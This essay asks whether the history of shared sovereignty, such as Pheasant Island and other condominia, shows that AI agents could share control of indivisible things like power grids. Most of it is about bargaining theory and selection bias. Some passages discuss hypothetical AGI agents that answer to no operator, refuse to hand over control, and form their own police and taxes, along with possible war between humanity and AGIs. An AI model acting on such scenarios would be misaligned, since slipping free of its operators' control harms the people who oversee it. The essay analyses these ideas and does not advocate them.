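# What the history of shared sovereignty can and cannot show about sharing control among AI agents

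## The argument from shared rule among states to shared control among AI agents

Two or more states have sometimes governed the same piece of land together. This is a form of co-sovereignty, which is rule over one territory or office by two or more parties, none of whom is subordinate to another in that rule. A condominium is a territory over which two or more states hold joint sovereignty without dividing it into national zones. Under rotation, the parties take turns, each holding the whole territory or office alone.

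These arrangements are a minor part of diplomatic history, but they bear on whether AI agents could share control. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals through a sequence of its own actions. Several agents could one day seek control of the same thing, such as a power grid or a government, and it might look impossible to divide. If France and Spain can share an island, perhaps two AI agents can share something of that kind. The inference has some appeal, but it is easy to draw stronger conclusions from the history than it supports.

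### Pheasant Island

Pheasant Island is an uninhabited islet of 6,820 square metres in the Bidassoa, the river that separates France from Spain near the Atlantic. Under the Treaty of Bayonne, which the two crowns signed on 2 December 1856, France and Spain own the island together, "pro indiviso" (undivided), and the frontier authorities of both countries must prosecute offences there jointly (*Treaty delimiting the frontier from the mouth of the Bidassoa*, English translation in the United Nations Treaty Series, 1979).

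The two governments could have divided the island, and they had a proposal to do so when they chose to share it. Nakatani (2022) traces the treaty's drafts in *世界唯一の「交代式」コンドミニウムとしての会議島*, a Japanese study of the island's legal status. A French draft of 1855 proposed undivided ownership, and another in January 1856 gave each country half. The negotiators then went back to undivided ownership.

France and Spain agreed to take turns only later. In May 1877 the Spanish side arrested five young people from Hendaye, on the French bank, who had landed on the island without permission. The French ambassador complained that the treaty did not settle whose courts had jurisdiction. France wanted each country to try its own nationals. Spain pointed out that somebody has to open an investigation before anyone knows who the offender is, and proposed that jurisdiction alternate. The talks lapsed, resumed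 in 1899 and produced a convention on 27 March 1901. *Ile de la Conférence* (Smaardijk, 2001), a mailing-list digest of an older article, gives its terms. The right to police the island passes from one country to the other every six months. Each country's courts try its own nationals, and the courts of the country policing the island at the time try anyone else.

On that account, only the policing rotates, and the two states hold title jointly all year. Nakatani goes further, describing sovereignty itself as changing hands every six months. Either way, the two governments took 24 years to settle who may arrest a trespasser on the uninhabited islet.

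### Why an indivisible stake matters

Whether a prize can be split bears on why rational states go to war, a puzzle that Fearon (1995) put at the centre of the study of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, and they know this beforehand, so rational states should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting.

In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. In general, let A win a war with probability *p*, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. If both sides are neutral about risk, they both prefer to war any settlement that gives A a share between *p* −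 *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this interval, called the bargaining range, is the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The result assumes that the prize can be divided. Suppose instead that the $100 prize is a throne, which only one of two princes can hold. Either possible settlement gives one prince everything and the other nothing, which is outside the range from $30 to $70. The prince who would get nothing does better by fighting, because fighting is worth $30 to him. So two rational princes go to war even though both know that it will waste $40 between them.

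Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it often applies. He finds indivisibility less compelling than his other two explanations: private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and commitment problems, where a party would have an incentive to break the deal later. Most disputes between states have many dimensions, so states can trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another, or they can pay each other. Where an issue has only two outcomes, the parties can draw lots or take turns. Fearon notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In the throne example, alternating evenly gives each prince about 50, which is well within the range.

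Fearon's argument is the theoretical basis for the hope that rivals can share what they cannot divide. But his own example, rotation between princes, was never tried. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War was which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon remarks that it doubtless occurred to no one to let the candidates alternate year by year. Alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. He thinks disputes are often indivisible in effect, usually because of domestic politics and similar mechanisms and seldom because of the nature of what is disputed. This leaves room for optimism about AI agents, since they need not have a court or a public to offend.

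Turn-taking also requires each party to give up control when its turn ends. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies Fearon's scheme to conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human capabilities. One of its examples is an indivisible holy site that two countries might allot by lottery. After the draw, the loser has no reason to concede rather than fight, unless some commitment binds it.

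Under rotation, the party in possession is tempted to break the agreement. In the throne example, suppose the other prince will fight if the incumbent refuses to leave. Handing over on schedule is worth about 50 to the incumbent and a war at even odds is worth 30, so he hands over. But if time on the throne raises his chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, war is worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 to him, and he does better by staying. (His rival, with a 20 per cent chance, would expect to gain nothing from a war and might not fight.) So a rotation with fair terms can still collapse at the first handover if holding the prize makes the holder stronger. Pheasant Island is not a test of this, because six months of policing an empty islet made neither France nor Spain stronger.

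One remedy is a court, empire, confederation or stronger power that can settle disputes between the co-rulers or punish a breach. The states in Fearon's model have no such higher authority.

### The argument in numbered premises

Nobody seems to have published an argument from condominia to AI agents, though recent writing on joint AGI projects between states may come closer to one than the works that follow.

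The closest argument to this one is in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025), which applies Fearon's bargaining model and lessons from the history of warfare to a possible conflict between humanity and AGIs. But Goldstein starts from the causes of war and reaches a pessimistic conclusion, so his argument is, if anything, the reverse of the argument from condominia. He thinks that failures of information and commitment are especially likely in such a conflict, and that human peace rests on a "fragile web of institutions" that may not carry over to AI systems.

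*AI rights for human safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, contains another part of the argument. It likens the rivalry between humans and AIs with conflicting goals to the rivalry between nations, but this comparison concerns relations between AIs and humans, not those among AIs. Clifton discusses relations among AGIs, but uses game theory and no historical cases of shared rule.

Two works on joint control of AI have a different subject again, because both are about people or states sharing control of an AI system. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) imagines two nations deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system they would own jointly, and warns that they could be pushed into an arms race if they fail to agree on its policy. *TASRA* (2023) calls for formal principles for sharing control of powerful systems, to reduce the risk of conflict over them.

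The argument therefore has to be reconstructed. A fair version runs as follows:

1. Rivals have shared stakes that seemed indivisible, either jointly or in turns.
2. Those arrangements lasted.
3. AI agents resemble those rivals in the respects that matter for sharing.
4. Therefore, AI agents could share such a stake too.

The conclusion that AI agents "could" share control is ambiguous. It may mean only that sharing is possible, or, more strongly, that sharing is likely to last once agreed. These two claims need very different evidence.

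One true case strongly supports the weak conclusion, because a single durable exception refutes the claim that an indivisible prize must always end up with one owner. Pheasant Island is a slightly awkward exception, since a draft cut it in half. The argument also still needs premise 3, because a case about states directly shows only what states can do. Much of the weak conclusion already follows from Fearon's model, which allows for alternation and lotteries without any historical evidence. History adds evidence that real rulers have carried out such a bargain.

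The strong conclusion depends on how often such arrangements lasted, and premise 2 is ambiguous about this. "Those arrangements lasted" can mean that some of them did or that most did. A reader who has just learned of an island that two states have owned in common for 170 years will easily take it to mean most. But one lasting case is compatible with a success rate of one in two or one in two hundred.

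A base rate is the share of cases in a class that had a given outcome, here the share of shared-rule arrangements that lasted. To apply a base rate to a new case, someone has to choose the class of past cases to use, called the reference class. Pheasant Island belongs both to the class of all condominia and to the class of uninhabited border islets, and the two classes may have very different rates.

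Even a well-chosen class of cases can mislead through survivorship bias, because observers are more likely to see the cases that lasted than the cases that ended. The Treaty of Bayonne provides a small example. Article 13 abolishes all but two of the agreements on common pasture along the frontier, on the ground that they "have often been prejudicial to tranquility and harmony". Shared grazing is not co-sovereignty, so these were not failed condominia. But the same treaty also confirmed the two states' sharing of the island, and people remember the island rather than the abolished agreements.

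Even a complete record would be distorted by selection into sharing, the process that brings some disputes, and not others, to joint rule. States may mostly share things that neither wants badly. According to Smaardijk, the river had worn Pheasant Island down to about 80 metres by 5 before engineers rescued it in 1861, and its value was highly symbolic. If most shared stakes are like that, a high success rate among them is poor evidence that sharing would work for a prize worth going to war over.

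Premise 3 is a claim about transport, which means applying a finding about one population to another. Suppose historians had counted every condominium and found that nine in ten lasted a century. That figure would be evidence about AI agents only if the agents shared the features that made states and princes keep their bargains.

### Which AI agents?

That depends heavily on which agents the premise is about. Present AI agents work under human operators. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes this part of its definition, under which agents form a society only if they operate under rules from the system or platform that hosts them. These rules cover what agents may do, what they can see, how conflicts are resolved and what follows from a violation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a looser set-up called federated governance, in which several organisations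 put their agents into one environment under a common agreement and no single organisation governs the whole. Its example is an open-source project whose contributors use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in parallel on the same codebase.

Those agents share a project under a common licence, a contribution agreement and review by the project's maintainers, who can reject changes and so are in effect a higher authority. If present agents cooperate smoothly on such a project, the right historical comparison is with co-rulers under an overlord, and the result would not show how the agents would behave with no higher authority.

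The argument is most interesting for hypothetical AI agents that have the abilities of AGI and no operator who can overrule them. Definitions of AGI do not require this independence. Salib and Goldstein (2026) define AGI by what a system can do, borrowing OpenAI's phrase about "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks, and they add that such systems can pursue high-level goals by carrying out complex plans. A system could have all of these abilities and still work for an operator who can overrule it. Goldstein sketches how a group of agents without such an operator might arise, with AI systems pooling their resources, setting up police forces and eventually taxing one another.

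He also restricts his analysis to systems with roughly human-level power, because models of strategic conflict stop applying when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. The argument from condominia needs a similar restriction. France and Spain could each make trouble for the other, and premise 3 requires AI agents that could also make trouble for each other.

Premise 3 could fail in either direction, because AI agents might keep bargains to share control more reliably than human rulers did, or less reliably. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that AI systems could help to resolve conflicts by searching through more possible settlements, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators. It adds that systems able to overcome human problems of cooperation may bring more complex ones of their own, much as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight among themselves.

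## How missing failures distort an estimate of success

To check premise 2 in its strong sense, that most shared arrangements lasted, we have to count the arrangements that failed as well as those that lasted. Many of the failures are hard to find because a case passes through up to three filters before a historian can discuss it. The first is selection into sharing, since the rulers had to choose joint rule or rotation over dividing what they claimed, selling it or fighting over it. The second is the snapshot filter, because a list of the arrangements in force today omits those that have ended. The third is the recording filter, which limits a search for ended arrangements to those that somebody documented in records that survive.

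The snapshot flatters sharing, and uneven recording usually does too. Selection into sharing can bias the estimate in either direction.

### Which disputes end in sharing

If states mainly share territory that neither wants badly, the success rate makes sharing look more effective than it is. But it is just as easy to imagine that states share only where neither side will accept a border, since a border is simpler to run than a joint administration. Sharing would then get the worst disputes, much as the best surgeon in a hospital may get the sickest patients, and the success rate would understate how well sharing works.

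The following invented figures show how much this can matter. They give the number of disputes that stayed settled.

| | Shared | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Hard disputes | 36 of 90 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All disputes | 45 of 100 (45%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Sharing succeeds more often than division in both easy and hard disputes, but its overall success rate is far lower because nine in ten of the shared disputes were hard. If the parties had instead shared 90 easy disputes and 10 hard ones, with the same success rates in each row, the overall rate would have been 85 per cent for sharing and 26 per cent for division.

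Even with a complete record, the raw success rate of shared arrangements does not show whether sharing helps. Finding that out requires comparing disputes that led to sharing with similar disputes that did not, as researchers have tried to do for power-sharing after civil wars.

### Uneven records

Suppose that an arrangement counts as a success if it lasts fifty years. Let *s* be the true share of successes among all the arrangements that rulers ever founded. Let *a* be the chance that a success leaves a record which a historian can find, and *b* the same chance for a failure. Out of *N* arrangements, the historian finds *N*·*s*·*a* successes and *N*·(1 − *s*)·*b* failures. *N* cancels, which leaves

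observed success share = *s*·*a* / (*s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*).

Suppose 20 of 100 arrangements succeed (*s* = 0.2), and the historian finds 90 per cent of the successes (*a* = 0.9) and 30 per cent of the failures (*b* = 0.3). The historian then has records of 18 successes and 24 failures, so the observed success rate is 18/42, or 43 per cent, more than double the true rate. If the archive were 100 times larger but had the same bias, the historian would still get 43 per cent and would be more confident in that wrong estimate.

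The observed odds of success are the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. To recover the true odds, the historian would need to know *b*, which depends on how many failures nobody can find. Suppose the observed success rate is 43 per cent and the historian somehow knows that *a* is 0.9. The true rate is 43 per cent if *b* is also 0.9, 20 per cent if *b* is 0.3, about 8 per cent if it is 0.1, and below 1 per cent if it is 0.01. The same 42 records are therefore consistent with sharing working nearly half the time or almost never.

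The Treaty of Bayonne shows how *a* and *b* can differ. France and Spain signed it in 1856, and the United Nations Treaty Series printed it in 1979, when it was still in force. A treaty of joint rule signed in the same year that had collapsed by 1870 would have had little chance of appearing there.

The bias reverses if failures leave more records than successes. Textbooks cover a joint occupation that ends in war, for example, but may omit two villages that quietly share an office for a century. Swapping the two chances in the example, so that *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.9, makes a true success rate of 20 per cent appear as 8 per cent. For treaties between states, failures still seem more likely than successes to be missing from the record, at least when the arrangement lapsed early and without violence.

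### What a snapshot leaves out

A list of the arrangements in force on a given date over-represents long-lived ones, even if no records have been lost. Suppose states set up one fragile arrangement and one robust arrangement every year, and the fragile ones last 5 years on average and the robust ones 200. Eventually, about 5 fragile and 200 robust arrangements will be in force at any time, because each kind gains one member a year and each member stays on the list for its lifetime. Robust arrangements then make up about 98 per cent of the list (200 of 205), although they were only half of those set up.

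Reaching that figure takes several centuries of steady founding, but the effect appears much sooner. If founding began only a hundred years ago, and arrangements of each kind have a constant yearly risk of ending, about 79 robust and 5 fragile arrangements are running today, so 94 per cent of the list is robust.

Under the same assumption of constant risk, half of all newly founded arrangements end within 14 years. This is the relevant figure for two parties considering sharing something for the first time, if they cannot tell in advance which kind of arrangement theirs will be. The same applies to anyone predicting how a new arrangement between AI agents would fare. If they looked only at the condominia that exist today, they would get the 98 per cent instead.

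### Counting arrangements that are still running

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, can partly correct this problem. It estimates survival one stage at a time, rather than from the share of listed arrangements that lasted fifty years. The first step is to calculate, for each age, the share of arrangements under observation at that age that survived to the next. Multiplying these shares up to a given age gives the chance that a new arrangement lasts that long.

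Survival analysis handles late entry, the statistician's term for cases that come under observation when they are already some years old. Suppose a historian has followed ten arrangements from their founding, and five of them ended within ten years. The historian also knows of twenty others, but only because they were already ten years old when the archives began. That makes 25 arrangements under observation at age ten, and 20 of these reach fifty. The naive calculation is that 20 of the 30 known arrangements lasted fifty years, or 67 per cent. But the twenty latecomers could not have failed in their first decade, because then nobody would have heard of them, so survival analysis leaves them out of the estimate for that decade. The chance of getting through the first ten years is 5/10, the chance of then reaching fifty is 20/25, and the product is 40 per cent.

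Arrangements that are still running need similar treatment. One that began in 1996 and is still in force in 2026 has survived thirty years, and no one knows whether it will reach fifty. Counting it as a success would be premature, but dropping it would discard thirty years of evidence. It belongs in the count up to age thirty and leaves it after that, without being recorded as having ended.

Judging a case too early can make a temporary improvement look like a success. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, discusses a case study of Chile by the economist Albert Hirschman. He suggested that inflation gets under control once competing groups learn that their competition is futile. Chilean inflation had fallen from 84 per cent in 1955 to 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961, the year his data stopped. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, those two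 years looked like a lull under one conservative government. A joint administration that has just had two quiet years may likewise be in a lull.

The method assumes that the cases observed at each age resemble all the cases that reached that age, which is false if historians keep better records of the healthier ones. It also cannot estimate the risk at ages nobody observed. If every known arrangement was first observed at age fifty, no calculation can recover the risk of the first fifty years. Researchers must also decide what counts as failure. Two states that amicably divide a condominium after thirty years have ended their co-sovereignty, but this is little evidence that sharing leads to war, so it is better to count peaceful and violent endings separately.

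### Wald's aircraft

The most famous example of survivorship bias concerns American bombers in the Second World War. In the popular story, the military wanted to add armour where returning planes had the most bullet holes, and the mathematician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places with the fewest, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, finds some truth in this story but very little evidence for its best parts. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice on armour. The closest thing to a source is a later note by his wartime colleague W. Allen Wallis, who recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits and that Wald had worked out how to estimate which parts were vulnerable.

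The memoranda are more useful here than the legend, because they show what Wald needed to know besides the holes. One example in Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, has 400 planes setting out and 359 returning. Of those that return, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Assume that enemy fire caused every loss, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability *q*, however many hits it has already taken. Then the 68 planes with one hit are what remains of 68/*q* planes that took one hit, the 29 are what remains of 29/*q*², and so on. Since 400 − 240 = 160 planes must have taken at least one hit,

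68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160,

and *q* comes out at about 0.85. The 160 depends on knowing that 400 planes took off. With only the 359 survivors to examine, every value of *q* would fit.

To find out which parts of the plane were vulnerable, Wald needed to know where hits fall on all planes, including those that go down. In his example, he assumes that they fall in proportion to area. The engines have 26.9 per cent of the area but only 19.3 per cent of the holes on returning planes, so the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 19.3/26.9, or 61 per cent. For the fuselage, with 34.6 per cent of the area and 38.6 per cent of the holes, it is 95 per cent. This calculation is impossible without knowing where hits fall. Wald illustrates this with a plane that has two areas, where all the holes on returning planes are in one of them. The enemy may never hit the other area, or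 every hit there may be fatal.

The history of shared rule has the same ambiguity, which matters a good deal for the argument about AI agents. Suppose that every surviving condominium covers land of little value. That could be because states rarely try to share valuable land, or because they often try and the arrangements collapse, and a list of survivors can't show which. If states rarely try, history offers almost no evidence about sharing something valuable, but if they often try and fail, it is a warning.

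Knowing how many planes took off limits how wrong an estimate of survival can be. When Wald did not know where the hits fell, he could find a lower bound on the chance of surviving a hit to one part by assuming that hits to all other parts were harmless, so that hits to this part caused every loss. A historian can make a similarly pessimistic assumption. In the earlier example, rulers founded 100 arrangements and left records of 42, of which 18 succeeded. If the historian knows the total and counts all 58 missing arrangements as failures, the success rate is at least 18 per cent. Counting them all as successes gives a ceiling of 76 per cent. If it is safe to assume that the missing arrangements did no better than the recorded ones, the ceiling falls to 43 per cent. That range is still wide, but its floor is well above the "below 1 per cent" that the records alone allowed.

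### What survivors have in common

People who study lasting arrangements usually want to learn why they lasted, so they naturally look for what they share. Suppose that 20 of 100 joint arrangements lasted, and that all 20 had a joint commission to handle complaints. If all 80 failures had one too, then only 20 per cent of the arrangements with a commission lasted, and the commission can't explain why those lasted and the others failed. If only 20 of the failures had one, then half of the arrangements with a commission lasted and none of those without one did. Someone who studied only the 20 survivors could not tell which of these cases was true.

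Geddes writes that studying only the successes yields "only half the information needed", and she illustrates this with a popular theory of economic development. Scholars had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, five fast-growing economies whose governments all kept tight control over organised labour. Many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression, using US government reports on human rights, and compared the scores with growth in output per head from 1960 to 1982. In this larger set, slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. She cautions that so simple a test cannot prove the theory false, but it does show that the five cases gave no good reason to believe it.

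Choosing cases by region can also mislead if the region was unusually successful. In her figures, differences in repression account statistically for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among East Asian countries alone, against 7 per cent in the full set. A specialist who studied every country in East Asia, fast and slow, would still have been misled, because the region as a whole grew unusually fast (5.2 per cent a year on average, against 2.2 in Latin America and 1.0 in Africa). Choosing cases by region was therefore nearly the same as choosing them by success. A historian of shared rule who studies only a peaceful stretch of Western Europe because the archives there are good runs the same risk, even without intending to select successes.

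Geddes tested a claim from the sociologist Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and attributed such revolutions partly to military pressure from abroad. Geddes took nine Latin American countries that had the social structure Skocpol thought necessary, and looked for revolutions within twenty years of a lost war that had brought invasion or loss of territory. She found seven such defeats with no revolution, one defeat followed by a revolution (Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952), and two revolutions without such a defeat. She took this to cast doubt on Skocpol's claim.

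In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon argues that the same data support Skocpol if she means only that foreign threat makes revolution more likely. They count against her if she means that threat always produces revolution, or that revolution never occurs without it. Revolution followed one defeat in eight. The nine countries were each independent for some 160 years, which makes about seventy twenty-year periods in total. By a rough count, revolution occurred in 2 of the 60 or so periods without a defeat, or about 3 per cent. Sekhon still agrees with the criticism of Skocpol's research design, because Skocpol had not supplied the cases needed for this comparison. Likewise, one condominium that collapsed despite having a joint commission would not show that commissions are useless, any more than Pheasant Island shows that they work.

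### Which non-events to count

The solution is to include negative cases, meaning those where the outcome of interest did not happen. But such cases are easy to find, and many are uninformative. Switzerland and Peru have no condominium, and neither do thousands of other pairs of states that have never had anything to share. Adding them all to a study would make sharing look extremely rare without explaining anything about it.

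Mahoney and Goertz (2004) argue in *The Possibility Principle* that researchers should choose only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. Which cases qualify depends on the question. If the question is why shared rule lasts, the negative cases are arrangements that rulers founded and that then broke down. A joint occupation due to expire after three years does not qualify, because it was never going to last fifty years. If the question is why rulers choose to share control, the negative cases are disputes in which they could have shared it but did something else.

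Deciding whether power could have been shared in a given case takes judgement. Fearon thought that alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to work in Spain. If he is right, rotation was never possible for the Spanish throne in 1870, and the case doesn't belong in the comparison. But someone who favours sharing could exclude almost any inconvenient case by deciding afterwards that sharing was never possible. The test of what was possible therefore has to rest on conditions that were visible before the outcome, and researchers should set it before they look at the results.

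Even then the cut-off can be arbitrary. *Appendix F*, which explains how a study of economic nationalism chose its cases, objects that the rule leaves the researcher to decide how much of each causal factor makes an outcome possible. The study tried the median of each factor and then the average, but neither cut-off could dismiss more than a negligible number of cases. It would be sensible to report the success rate of shared rule under both a strict cut-off and a loose one, and to worry if the two rates differ much.

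### Can a case study do without rates?

Many historians would say that this misses the point of their work, which is to follow one case closely, document by document, to find out how it came about, rather than to estimate success rates. This method is known as process tracing. Mahoney (2012) phrases the question as "Was X a cause of Y in case Z?" Seawright notes that, on many modern definitions of causation, the logic of causal inference does not require comparing cases.

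This reply has merit. A historian with the diplomatic letters could establish that alternating jurisdiction settled the quarrel over arrests on Pheasant Island without studying any failed condominiums. Even Geddes thinks studies of selected cases are ideal for working out how things happen and for suggesting causes, and Sekhon values them for discovering mechanisms. A mechanism that demonstrably worked once is better evidence for the weak conclusion, that sharing is possible, than a survival date alone, because it shows what the parties did to keep the arrangement going.

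A surviving case such as Pheasant Island gives less support to the strong conclusion that sharing is likely to last. Collier and Mahoney (1996) argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that selection bias should concern even researchers who do not care whether their findings generalise. A historian of Pheasant Island, for example, has to decide which of many events kept the peace there, and will rely on a general sense of what usually keeps the peace. If that sense comes from other arrangements that survived, the historian's explanation will be biased too. Someone who wants to know whether alternation tends to settle such quarrels also needs cases where two governments took turns and kept quarrelling.

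## The modern record of territories under joint sovereignty

Lawyers have catalogued cases of joint rule for decades, including ones that ended. Early works include Abdalla El-Erian's *Condominium and Related Situations in International Law* (1952) and Alain Coret's *Le condominium* (1960). Samuels (2008) draws on both in *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice*, a long article that argues for reviving the idea. A much-used online list has fifteen condominia in force and more than thirty that have ended.

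Coret recorded that Japan gave up its share of the island of Sakhalin in 1875, and that Schleswig-Holstein passed to Prussia after a war. So the catalogues include some failures, but their coverage is patchy. Samuels does not discuss Oregon, Togoland or the zone that Saudi Arabia shared with Kuwait, and the online list leaves out Sakhalin and Trieste. They also differ on Bosnia's status. Samuels describes it as being, at least in theory, under the joint authority of Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire until 1908, while the online list describes it as a condominium of Austria and Hungary that began in 1908.

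Samuels discusses eight of the eleven ended cases in the table below, and six of those eight are on the online list. If the compilers had worked independently, this would suggest that the list has about three-quarters of all ended cases. But both were more likely to include famous cases, so the true figure is probably lower.

Later catalogues list more endings partly because more time has passed. Five of the eleven territories were still under joint rule when El-Erian's book appeared in 1952, and all five arrangements had ended by the close of 1980. Pheasant Island was also under joint rule in 1952 and still is, but a reader at the time could not easily have told which arrangements would last. The online list also adds wartime occupations, such as the joint control of Northern Dobruja by Germany, Austria-Hungary and Bulgaria in the First World War. It would be unfair to count these as failures,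 since hardly anyone expected them to be permanent.

### How eleven arrangements ended

The areas and populations here are rough and only indicate scale.

| Territory | Rulers | Years | Area (km²) | Population | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moresnet | Prussia, then Germany; the Netherlands, then Belgium | 1816–1919 | 3.5 | A few hundred, later a few thousand | German annexation in wartime, then award to Belgium |
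| Oregon | Britain, United States | 1818–1846 | Over 1 million | Tens of thousands, mostly indigenous | Partition |
| Sakhalin | Russia, Japan | 1855–1875 | 75,000 | A few thousand | Absorption by Russia |
| Schleswig-Holstein | Austria, Prussia | 1864–1866 | 18,000 | 1 million | War, then absorption by Prussia |
| Samoa | Britain, Germany, United States | 1889–1899 | 3,000 | 35,000 | Partition |
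| Sudan | Britain, Egypt | 1899–1956 | 2.5 million | 10 million | Independence |
| New Hebrides | Britain, France | 1906–1980 | 12,000 | 110,000 | Independence |
| Togoland | Britain, France | 1914–1916 | 90,000 | 1 million | Partition |
| Saudi–Kuwaiti neutral zone | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait | 1922–1970 | 5,000 | Mostly nomads | Partition |
| Canton and Enderbury | Britain, United States | 1939–1979 | Under 20 | A few hundred at most | Independence, as part of Kiribati |
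| Trieste | Britain and the United States in one zone, Yugoslavia in the other | 1947–1954 | 740 | 350,000 | Partition |

Five of the arrangements ended in partition, three in independence and two in war. Sakhalin is the only one that a single party absorbed in peacetime. In both wars, one co-ruler attacked another. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 for reasons unrelated to Moresnet, which it annexed the next year. Schleswig-Holstein is the only case in which the co-rulers went to war partly over the territory they shared.

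The median lifetime is 28 years, and three of the eleven lasted at least fifty. This record is less impressive than Pheasant Island's, but a table of ended cases understates how long joint sovereignty lasts because it omits arrangements that still exist, whereas a list of current cases overstates it. With Pheasant Island included, four of twelve reached fifty years.

Partition covers very different events. Britain and the United States split Oregon by treaty in 1846, without a war. In Samoa, the powers backed rival candidates for the kingship, and British and American warships shelled the area around Apia, the capital, a few months before the partition. When Saudi Arabia and Kuwait divided their zone, each took over the government of one part, but they went on sharing the oil equally. Since they kept joint ownership of the zone's most valuable resource, it would be odd to count that partition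 simply as a failure of sharing.

Shared control of Sakhalin ended when Japan gave up its claim to the island in exchange for the northern Kuril Islands. Fearon thought this kind of bargain across issues made most disputes divisible. The trade also suggests that, after twenty years of sharing, both governments preferred to own different islands outright.

### Which of these were condominia?

Samuels sensibly argues that a state can claim a territory is a condominium only if each side accepts that the territory belongs to both jointly. Several of the eleven territories fail this test, judging by the text of their treaties.

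The Anglo-American convention of 1818 left Oregon open to citizens of both countries and preserved each country's claims. Britain and the United States made a similar arrangement in 1939 for Canton and Enderbury, two Pacific atolls useful for landing aircraft. Their agreement, which Samuels quotes, set up joint control for fifty years "without prejudice to their respective claims". The Samoa Act of 1889 declared the islands independent and neutral. Britain and France held Togoland, a German colony, under wartime occupation. The peace treaty with Italy made Trieste a free territory under the protection of the United Nations Security Council. Allied and Yugoslav troops were to administer it until a governor took over, but none ever did.

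A definition that excludes these five nearly doubles the median lifetime, from 28 years to about 52, and raises the share that lasted fifty years from three in eleven to three in six. This is because the excluded arrangements were mostly provisional, and provisional arrangements tend to be short. A study of whether rivals can share a territory permanently should probably leave them out, but they belong in a study of what happens when rivals postpone a dispute over a territory by governing it together.

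Not all of the remaining six are clear cases either. Sudan was formally a condominium of Britain and Egypt, and both flags flew there, but Samuels reports that Britain controlled the administration and the army entirely. Britain was also the dominant power in Egypt. Sudan, the largest and most populous case in the table, barely qualifies if co-sovereignty requires that neither ruler be subordinate to the other.

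### Scoring independence

Independence ended joint rule in Sudan, the New Hebrides, and Canton and Enderbury. This does not by itself show that the arrangements failed, because colonies with a single ruler were becoming independent in the same decades. Kenya, which Britain ruled alone, became independent in 1963. The end of the New Hebrides condominium in 1980 is therefore weak evidence that sharing was unstable, since French or British rule alone would probably have ended around then too.

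Survival analysis can treat arrangements that ended in independence as still running when they were last counted, at independence. Six of the eleven arrangements had ended by 28 years, leaving five. Canton and Enderbury drop out of the calculation at 40 years. Of the other four, only the Saudi–Kuwaiti zone ended before fifty years. The chance of lasting fifty years is therefore 5/11 × 3/4, or 34 per cent, compared with 27 per cent if independence counts as failure. The difference is small because Sudan and the New Hebrides had already passed fifty years when they became independent.

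This treatment assumes that independence had nothing to do with how well the co-rulers got on, which is doubtful for Sudan. Egypt renounced the condominium in 1951, and Britain and Egypt each came to prefer an independent Sudan to one that the other controlled, so their rivalry helped to end joint rule. In the New Hebrides, Britain and France also disagreed, in the last months before independence, about how to deal with a secessionist revolt on one of the islands.

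For the people who lived under joint rule, its end was the success. How long an arrangement lasted shows only partly whether it worked for its rulers, and doesn't show whether it worked for the people they ruled.

### The arrangements still running

If states shared only territory that neither wanted badly, the record of sharing would be seriously biased, and today's condominia are the obvious place to check. Eleven of the fifteen on the online list have no residents. They include stretches of river, two lakes, a dam, a road and Pheasant Island.

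Many of these territories are large, and some are valuable. Antarctica covers 14 million square kilometres, and the part of the Río de la Plata that Argentina and Uruguay share is larger than Belgium. Brazil and Paraguay share a stretch of the Paraná that powers the Itaipu dam, one of the largest power stations in the world. Argentina and Paraguay own equal shares of the Yacyretá dam further downstream.

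Several entries also fail the test of joint ownership:

- The Antarctic Treaty freezes existing claims to territory and creates no joint title. Seven states still have claims.
- Sudan and South Sudan both claim Abyei.
- Brčko lies inside a single state, Bosnia and Herzegovina.
- Benin and Burkina Faso jointly administer Koalou, with about 5,000 people, until they settle who owns it.
- Austria and Germany regard the main part of Lake Constance as shared, but Switzerland holds that the border runs down the middle.
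- Australia lets traditional Indonesian fishers work in an area off its northern coast, and the list counts this as a condominium.
- Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed in 2025 that the Tort-Kocho road would belong to neither of them.

That leaves eight entries, and a strict lawyer would exclude more. Under the Yacyretá treaty, for instance, the parties share ownership of the installations, which is closer to owning a factory together than to governing a country together. All four entries with residents have dropped out, and the remaining eight consist entirely of water or things standing in it.

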